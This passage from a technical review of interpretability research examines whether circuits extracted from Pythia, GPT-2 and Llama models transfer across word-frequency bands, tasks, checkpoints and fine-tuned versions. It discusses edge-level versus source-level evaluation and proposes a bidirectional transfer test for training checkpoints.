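Some edges appear in the circuits for all five conditions, and these form a shared core. In Pythia-1.4b the core alone gets about 12% of the answers right, compared with 88% for a full circuit. Makou and colleagues added a band's other edges to the core and measured how much accuracy rose on that band and on the other conditions:

$$\text{transfer efficiency} = \frac{\text{average gain on the other conditions}}{\text{gain on the circuit's own condition}}$$

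A value of 1 means the added edges help every condition equally, and 0 means they help only the condition they came from. The gains in the table are in percentage points.

| Model | Gain, own condition | Gain, other conditions | Gain from random edges | Transfer efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 12.2 | 9.9 | 1.4 | 81% |
| Pythia-160m | 30.4 | 28.2 | 2.8 | 93% |
| Pythia-410m | 45.0 | 43.4 | 2.4 | 96% |
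| Pythia-1b | 51.3 | 48.5 | 2.7 | 94% |
| Pythia-1.4b | 75.6 | 73.3 | 1.0 | 97% |

The paper defines the added edges as those found in only one condition, but they seem to include every edge in the circuit outside the core, even those shared by two, three or four conditions. In all five models, the gain on the circuit's own condition equals the whole gap between the core and the full circuit. It would not be surprising if the shared edges helped several conditions. The result still shows that whole circuits transfer well, but it is weaker evidence about the edges unique to one band.

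Other results suggest that those edges are mostly noise. Between 87% and 93% of them appeared in only one of the three extractions for their own band. A circuit made of edges shared by at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the gap between the core and the full circuit in every model except Pythia-70m. That model's results are less informative because it gets only 30% to 67% of the prompts right. Makou and colleagues call this pattern phantom specialization because the circuits look specialized but don't act that way.

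The averages do hide one large difference. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on the two more common bands, but circuits from the common bands scored only 71.7% on the rarer ones. An invented example shows how this can happen without any average advantage for a circuit's own band:

| Circuit | Tested on rarer words | Tested on common words |
|---|---|---|
| Found with rarer words | 90% | 94% |
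| Found with common words | 76% | 80% |

Circuits average 85% both on the band of words they were found with and on the other band. The common-word circuit scores 14 points lower on rarer words than the rarer-word circuit does, but it also scores lower on common words, so it is a worse circuit overall.

Circuit size could explain the real asymmetry. The circuits from the rarest band kept 3.2% of Pythia-1.4b's edges, compared with 2.5% for the most common band, and the larger circuits contain more of the edges that the smaller ones use. When Makou and colleagues repeated the main tests on subject-verb agreement, the circuits for rarer words were not consistently larger, and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models. Transfer efficiency on that task was 94% to 99%.

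In the copying task, circuits also had a slight advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points on their own band. Makou and colleagues think this comes from replacing the missing edges with corrupted activations. The advantage vanished when they used zeros instead, but the three largest models then performed close to chance, which left little room for an advantage. When they used averages, the estimated advantage in those three models was 4.8 to 6.9 points. This was not statistically significant, but the estimate was larger and noisier, so it is poor evidence that the true advantage is zero.

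### Swapping internal states

Transfer tests leave certain connections intact but don't show what those connections carry, so Makou and colleagues also ran interchange interventions, which swap internal states between prompts. They ran the model on a prompt from one band, replaced the residual stream at the last position with the state from another band's prompt, and checked whether the model gave the second prompt's answer. At the best layer, the four larger models did so at least 94% of the time. Using two prompts from the same band changed this rate by at most 0.4 points.

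This is causal evidence, but it covers only part of the computation. Swapping worked best in late layers, such as layer 21 of 24 in Pythia-1.4b, where the last position probably already holds the answer. Swapping in that answer would work just as well if the model had computed it in a different way.

The models did reach their final answers later for rare words (78% to 90% of the way through the layers) than for common words (61% to 72%). The extracted circuits showed nearly the same timing as the full models. Circuits can therefore be largely interchangeable across inputs even when the model reaches its answers at different depths.

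### A case with two known mechanisms

High transfer is informative only if the same method gives low transfer when the mechanisms differ. To check this, Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of each prompt indicated whether the model should copy the token that had followed an earlier occurrence of the query token, or ignore the rest of the prompt and answer from a memorized table.

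Seven of the models learned both rules. In six of these, disabling the attention heads in the last three of the four layers impaired copying but not the memorized answers, while disabling the MLP blocks in those layers had the opposite effect. The researchers therefore knew before extracting any circuits that the two rules depended on different components.

In these six models, circuits for the same rule had an average edge similarity of 0.79 and worked equally well on one another's samples. Circuits for different rules had a similarity of 0.21, compared with 0.14 expected from their sizes alone. Transfer efficiency was −6%, so the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

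The method can evidently distinguish two mechanisms when one uses attention heads and the other uses MLP blocks. Further training may often change a model more subtly, so a control with two rules that share most of their components would better show what the test can detect between checkpoints.

### Edge-level and source-level evaluation

All the transfer results above come from edge-level evaluation, in which only the selected edges carry activations from the clean input. Researchers more often use source-level evaluation or something close to it. Source-level evaluation keeps all of a node's outgoing edges if the circuit includes at least one of them. For example, a head in layer 10 of Pythia-1.4b (counting from 0) has 222 outgoing edges if each later head has a single input. If the circuit includes three of them, edge-level evaluation keeps only those three, while source-level evaluation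 keeps all 222.

The shared core in Pythia-1.4b got about 12% of the answers right at edge level and about 97% at source level. This 85-point gap is the largest that Makou and colleagues found, and the smallest was 22 points, in Pythia-70m. These figures are for the core, which lacks many of a full circuit's edges. A full circuit in Pythia-1.4b already scores 88% at edge level, so moving to source level can add at most 12 points.

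Source-level evaluation scores a circuit only by which nodes have a selected outgoing edge, so two circuits with the same source nodes get the same score in a given model, even if they share no edges. This is a particular problem for comparing checkpoints, because the score can't show whether a model has kept its nodes but changed the connections between them.

That is a good reason to test circuits at edge level, but it doesn't make edge similarity a good measure of whether the mechanism changed. Edge similarity measures how many edges two circuits share, whereas an edge-level test checks whether one circuit's edges are enough to do the task. In Pythia-1.4b, only 21% to 27% of the edges recurred in all three extractions from a band, yet circuits from one sample did as well on the other samples as on their own.

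### Why many circuits can fit one behavior

The simplest reason is redundancy, since a slight change in the inputs or weights can decide which of two interchangeable edges ACDC keeps. Consistent with this, Makou and colleagues ranked edges with EAP-IG and found that the edges unique to one band mostly fell at or beyond the cutoff for a circuit of the same size.

Models can also compensate when an important attention head is disabled, because other heads then contribute more. McGrath and colleagues called this the Hydra effect in 2023, and the backup name movers in GPT-2 small are an example. A head that does most of the computation for a task in the intact model can therefore look unimportant in a patching experiment, and the extraction method may leave it out.

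Neither explanation requires the model to contain a complete spare circuit. When Makou and colleagues disabled only a circuit's edges, accuracy fell to zero for 69 of the 75 circuits and to at most 0.44% for the others. If the model had a second complete circuit elsewhere, it should have kept some of its performance. The alternative circuits probably share some essential edges and differ in edges that can replace each other.

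Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit, and they found 85 that gave perfect answers on their own.

They then tried to interpret each neuron in those circuits as a logic gate, and found an average of about 536 valid interpretations per circuit. One reason is that a neuron's activations can fit more than one gate. The numbers here are invented:

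| Inputs | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron's activation | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | |
| Read as 1 if above 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | OR |
| Read as 1 if above 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | AND |

Each reading is valid if the later neurons can be interpreted consistently with it, and the number of possible interpretations multiplies with such choices across a circuit. As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of interpretations per network rose from 38 to 910,000. Training the network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates.

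A circuit's nodes don't determine its edges. In an XOR network with two hidden layers of two neurons each, the same neurons can give perfect answers with several different sets of connections, including two sets of the same size. Comparing those two circuits would give a node similarity of 1 and an edge similarity below 1, even though the network had not changed.

These networks have only four possible inputs, apart from added noise, so getting every answer right is a lenient test. A language task has far more inputs, which should rule out more candidate circuits, but a language model also has far more possible circuits. Méloux and colleagues don't claim that their counts carry over to language models, but they argue that anyone who thinks the problem goes away in larger models needs to show why.

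They also point out that having many valid explanations may not matter if the goal is to predict or control a model, since any one of them might be enough. It matters more when researchers compare checkpoints, because they then treat a difference between two explanations as a difference between two models.

### When the computation really does differ

Some evidence suggests that different circuits do compute different things. According to Makou and colleagues, Franco and colleagues (2026) traced a separate IOI circuit for each prompt in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B. The circuits fell into families, and different sentence templates systematically produced different circuits. A name mover could receive or carry quite different internal signals under different templates but still play the same overall role. Franco and colleagues didn't run transfer tests, so some of the families may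 be interchangeable.

Mahaut and Franzon (2025) found that models can produce similar-looking repetition through different internal computations. Neither similar outputs nor different edges are enough to establish whether two circuits share a mechanism.

The finding about name movers is also a problem for transfer tests. If a head changes its rule while every edge stays in place, as with head A in the earlier three-head model, the two checkpoints have identical circuits, and each transfers perfectly on ordinary IOI sentences.

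A transfer test can also miss a change in where the model uses an edge. Makou and colleagues kept or removed each edge at all prompt positions at once. If the model uses the same edge at different positions in two conditions, the edge counts as shared and still transfers.

### Earlier tests across tasks and models

Hanna and colleagues argued in 2024 that overlap can't replace a direct test of faithfulness. Their clearest example compares GPT-2 small's circuits for naming the country of a given capital and for naming the category that something belongs to, such as "gems" for diamonds. The two circuits had a node similarity of 0.58. The category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capital task, but the capital circuit reached only 0.2 on the category task. The circuits for two versions of the Greater-Than task had a similar overlap, 0.64, but each worked well on the other's inputs.

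The category circuit was much larger than the others, which probably helped it transfer. Hanna and colleagues also note that some edges, such as the one from the input to the first MLP block, matter much more than others. A circuit that lacks such an edge can fail despite high overlap.

Later work added a way to decide when a transfer has failed. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* compares an imported circuit with the one found on the target inputs:

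$$\text{shortfall}(i \to j) = f(C_j, D_j) - f(C_i, D_j)$$

$f(C_i, D_j)$ is the faithfulness of the circuit from inputs $i$ when tested on inputs $j$. Transfer fails only if the shortfall is larger than the noise floor, the amount a circuit's measured faithfulness can vary with the choice of test examples. If the two sets of inputs have different noise floors, the larger one applies. The paper treats two circuits as distinct mechanisms only if transfer fails in both directions.

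The shortfall can be misleading when a circuit outperforms the full model. In the earlier entity-binding example, the P8 circuit scores 96% on P3's inputs, 12 points below the P3 circuit's 108%, but 96% is closer to the full model's 100%. Comparing each circuit's distance from 100% would avoid this problem.

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) found a circuit of 72 attention heads in Llama-7B and ran the same heads in three fine-tuned versions of the model. In their task, the model reads a description of the contents of seven boxes and must say what is in one of them. Two of the fine-tuned versions had learned arithmetic, Goat-7B with LoRA and FLoat-7B without it.

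| Model | Fine-tuned on | Full model's accuracy | Llama-7B's circuit | Random circuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | – | 66% | 66% | 0% |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% | 0% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic | 82% | 73% | 1% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic | 82% | 72% | 1% |

The original circuit performed better in the two arithmetic models than all of Llama-7B did before fine-tuning. When Prakash and colleagues extracted new circuits from those models, they found 175 heads in each, including nearly all of the original 72. Node similarity with the original circuit can therefore be at most 72/175, or 0.41. The original heads alone still supplied 88% to 89% of the accuracy, even though that figure suggests a large change.

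They also copied activations from the fine-tuned models' circuits into Llama-7B. This improved its answers, so the models' internal representations must have been fairly compatible. They then changed one feature of the prompt at a time to learn what each group of heads passes on. The heads track where in the text the right box appears, in both the base and the fine-tuned models. This second experiment goes further than the transfer test because it compares what the heads do.

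The finding that fine-tuning kept the same circuit for entity tracking may be compatible with the arithmetic study by Wang and colleagues, even though edges changed more than nodes in that study. The transfer test for entity tracking kept every connection between the chosen heads and left all the MLP blocks working, so it would have succeeded even if fine-tuning had rewired those heads among themselves.

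*Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) moved circuits between models of different sizes and compared them with circuits found directly in the target model. Transfer from a larger model to a smaller one was often easier than the reverse. Moving circuits between models requires a way of aligning the models' components, which isn't necessary for checkpoints from one training run.

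### A transfer test for checkpoints

To run this kind of test on an early checkpoint A and a later checkpoint B, one could do the following:

1. Extract several circuits from each checkpoint, using a different sample of prompts each time and the same number of edges.
2. Take the list of edges from an A circuit and keep only those edges in model B. Fill the others with B's own activations on the corrupted inputs.
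3. Measure performance on new prompts, and compare it with B's own circuits and with random circuits.
4. Do the same in the other direction, with B's edges in model A.

The result can be put on a scale from random performance to that of B's own circuits:

$$T(A \to B) = \frac{f(C_A, B) - f(R, B)}{f(C_B, B) - f(R, B)}$$

Here $f(C_A, B)$ is the performance of A's edges in model B, and $R$ is the set of random circuits. If B's own circuits score 90%, A's score 83% and the random ones score 20%, then $T$ is 63/70, or 0.90. Comparing the 7-point shortfall with the variation among B's own circuits shows whether it is more than noise.

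The choice of random circuits matters a great deal. Random heads scored 0% to 1% in the entity-tracking study, and every circuit in the copying study beat 100 random circuits of the same size, so these baselines are easy to beat. A test of whether the connections matter should keep the nodes of the A circuit and choose random edges between them. If these circuits do as well as B's own circuit, the test can't show whether rewiring matters, because almost any wiring of those nodes would work as well.

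If each checkpoint's own circuits work well and clearly beat the random ones, there are four possible outcomes:

| A's edges in B | B's edges in A | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Work | Either set is enough at both checkpoints, so the difference between the lists is not evidence of a new mechanism |
| Work | Fail | B can still use the old connections, but its own circuit relies on some that were not enough at A |
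| Fail | Work | The old connections are no longer enough, and the ones B uses already worked at A |
| Fail | Fail | The necessary connections have changed, although the algorithm may be the same |

A failure is easier to interpret if one then adds the edges found only in the B circuit to the A circuit, starting with the highest-scoring. The change is probably small if one or two edges restore performance, but if it takes hundreds, much more of the wiring has changed.

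B's edges can also fail in A because A can't do the task, as with Pythia-1.4B on the harder arithmetic problems before fine-tuning. Then only the test of A's edges in B is very informative. If the old edges worked as well as the new ones in the fine-tuned model, the edge changes Wang and colleagues counted would not show that the model needed new connections.

Success in both directions would not establish whether the model follows the same rule. Testing that requires inputs for which the candidate rules predict different outputs, or a test of what the heads do, such as the path-patching ratios from the pretraining study.

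Researchers have done parts of this. Ou and colleagues come closest. They imposed edge layouts on GPT-2 small throughout training and compared the results with each checkpoint's own circuit, using the share of facts whose right answer was among the model's ten most likely predictions. Prakash and colleagues compared a base model's circuit with random ones, but tested heads instead of edges. Chhabra and colleagues ran GPT-2 small's original IOI circuit in fine-tuned versions of the model and compared it with the new circuits.

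No published study appears to have combined edge-level tests in both directions with repeated extractions and random circuits. Makou and colleagues name Pythia's training checkpoints as a subject for future work. Extracting their 75 circuits took about 736 GPU-hours, but testing a saved circuit in another checkpoint needs only forward passes. Anyone who has already extracted circuits across training could therefore run most of the combined test with little extra compute.
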